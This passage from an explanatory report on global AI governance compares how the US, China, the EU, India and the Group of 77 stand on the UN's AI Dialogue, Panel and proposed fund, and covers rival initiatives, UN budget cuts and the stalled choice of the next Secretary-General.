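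India hosted the summit where Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, which brought the proposal attention but was not an endorsement. The outcomes the South Centre describes do not include a contribution to the fund. The summit also drew attention to the Panel and the Dialogue. The South Centre thinks the UN is the best place to turn the summit's promises into action, but this is its own view, not India's official position.

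The Chinese announcements do not mention India as a WAICO member. India's projects compete with WAICO to offer developing countries AI help that does not depend on American leadership.

### The European Union

The European Union supports the Dialogue and the Panel, and cares most about the Panel's independence. After the February vote, Cyprus spoke for the EU's members and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. It called on the experts to protect the Panel's scientific quality and independence, which it considered essential to the Panel's legitimacy. Britain made a similar statement and also asked the experts to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

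Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, took the same position in Geneva, according to Brookings. Like the UN experts, he warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies. The EU needs a voluntary data framework less than most governments do, because its own data protection law already applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

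European support would matter more for the fund than for another declaration, because many of the UN's most reliable donors are in Europe. So far, the EU has made its large AI investments at home.

### The positions side by side

The table compares what each government or group has done. The entries for the fund and the data framework mostly describe related policies, because governments have not had to decide on either proposal.

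| Government or group | Dialogue and Panel | Global AI fund | Rules for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Opposes both, but sent an adviser to Geneva | Is cutting its spending on the UN | Wants each country to govern data itself |
| **China** | Supports the Panel and wants it to focus on capacity | Shares the aim, but has founded its own organisation | Hosts the new World Data Organisation |
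| **Group of 77** | Supports both and wants a fair say in AI governance | Wants more help with capacity | Several members want principles on equity |
| **European Union** | Supports both and stresses the Panel's independence | Spends mainly through its own programmes | Already has its own strict law |
| **India** | Drew attention to both at its summit | Prefers voluntary sharing of resources | Has its own law, which exempts public personal data |

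### Other routes for attention and money

Governments that want to cooperate on AI have many alternatives to the UN. The United States leads two of them. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and the initiative had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours economic growth.

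In July the State Department invited bids for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money is for a system that tracks shipments of chips and minerals, starting with ports in Panama. It would not train teachers or help universities rent compute, but Pax Silica does add meetings for governments that have few officials to attend them.

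Countries can join rival groups at the same time. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American project, in June and signed the agreement for WAICO, the Chinese one, three weeks later. Pax Silica also includes the EU, Germany, and Costa Rica and El Salvador, which both helped to negotiate and lead the UN Dialogue. Many governments treat the American and Chinese projects as additions to the UN process.

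#### The Manchester Compact

Britain proposed another approach on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four elements: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

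The G20 consists of large economies, the EU and the African Union. Its members include the United States and China, so a compact it adopted would cover the countries where companies build most of the world's advanced AI. It could also extend the sharing of information about incidents beyond those two countries. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States has repeatedly rejected international frameworks for AI. Britain may have to choose between a vague text that the United States accepts and a stronger one that the United States refuses to sign.

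The compact would overlap more with the Dialogue than with the fund or the data framework, since its four elements include no promise of money or training data. Its timing could help the UN, because diplomats will be working on both texts in 2027 and could reuse agreed wording, but it could also draw ministers away from the UN's meeting in New York. Most of the 118 countries outside earlier AI initiatives have no seat of their own at the G20, although the African Union represents those in Africa.

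### The UN's shortage of money

American funding cuts have hit the UN hard, and the Trump administration has withdrawn from several UN agencies or plans to. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said the organisation had tried to become "everything to everyone" and should go on a diet (Lederer, 2026, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*). Anyone who holds this view could easily object to a new UN programme on AI.

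American cuts to UN funding would not directly reduce the AI fund, which would depend on voluntary contributions and could sit outside the UN. The indirect effects may be worse, because UN agencies are asking for replacement money from the same European and Asian governments that might contribute to the fund. A minister with $25 million to spare would find it much easier to defend spending it on food aid than on an untested AI fund.

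The Dialogue and the Panel are cheap by comparison, but both also seek voluntary contributions. A shortage of money makes gifts from technology companies more tempting, which could undermine the independence that the EU and Britain consider essential. It also leaves few staff to design the fund. China can move faster with WAICO partly because, as host, it can pay to set it up.

### The next Secretary-General

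Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the UN has not chosen his successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly appoints that person. A candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026).

In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, every leading candidate faced opposition from at least one of those five. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) breaks down the leaked results.

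| Candidate | Current role | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rebeca Grynspan** | Head of UNCTAD, the UN trade and development agency | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| **Lana Nusseibeh** | Diplomat from the United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| **Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett** | Guyana's ambassador to the UN | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| **Rafael Grossi** | Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

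If the Council doesn't agree in time, a senior UN official might act as caretaker. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) also mentions extending Guterres's term. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, had expected a deal before Christmas but now finds a vacancy more plausible every day.

#### What depends on the choice?

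The Panel and the Dialogue could continue fairly easily during a vacancy, because the Panel's members serve until February 2029 and the General Assembly has already decided to hold a second Dialogue in 2027.

The fund depends far more on the Secretary-General. Guterres set its target, wrote its financing plan and promised to send recommendations to the Assembly. A caretaker would probably not launch a $3 billion appeal. Extending Guterres's term would keep the fund's main advocate in office, but donors might still wait to hear from a permanent successor.

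The selection also discourages candidates from campaigning for a UN fund or stronger global rules on AI, because they need to avoid an American veto. American officials consider none of the candidates ideal, and Waltz wants a leader who will return the UN's focus to peace and security.

#### The candidates and AI

Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, has the clearest record on AI of the candidates for UN secretary-general. She appeared with five other candidates at a UN town hall in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. As the UN's human rights chief, she led work on a 2021 report about privacy and AI, which recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and suspending the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining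 Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the report with helping campaigners who want firm limits on AI. Bachelet is not among the four leading candidates in the latest poll.

Grynspan's current job is closer to data, since her agency supports the UN commission whose working group is trying to agree on data governance. She would therefore know about the dispute between the United States and developing countries. Grossi runs the nuclear agency that the UN experts discussed as a precedent for AI, though they did not recommend copying it. These jobs show what the candidates know about, but don't commit them to any of the proposals.

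Hickok and colleagues think continuing Guterres's AI initiatives, including the fund, will be a key task for his successor. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which sent its own proposals to the Advisory Body and so has a stake in the outcome. A new Secretary-General who took office on 1 January would have about four months before the second Dialogue opens in New York on 3 May.
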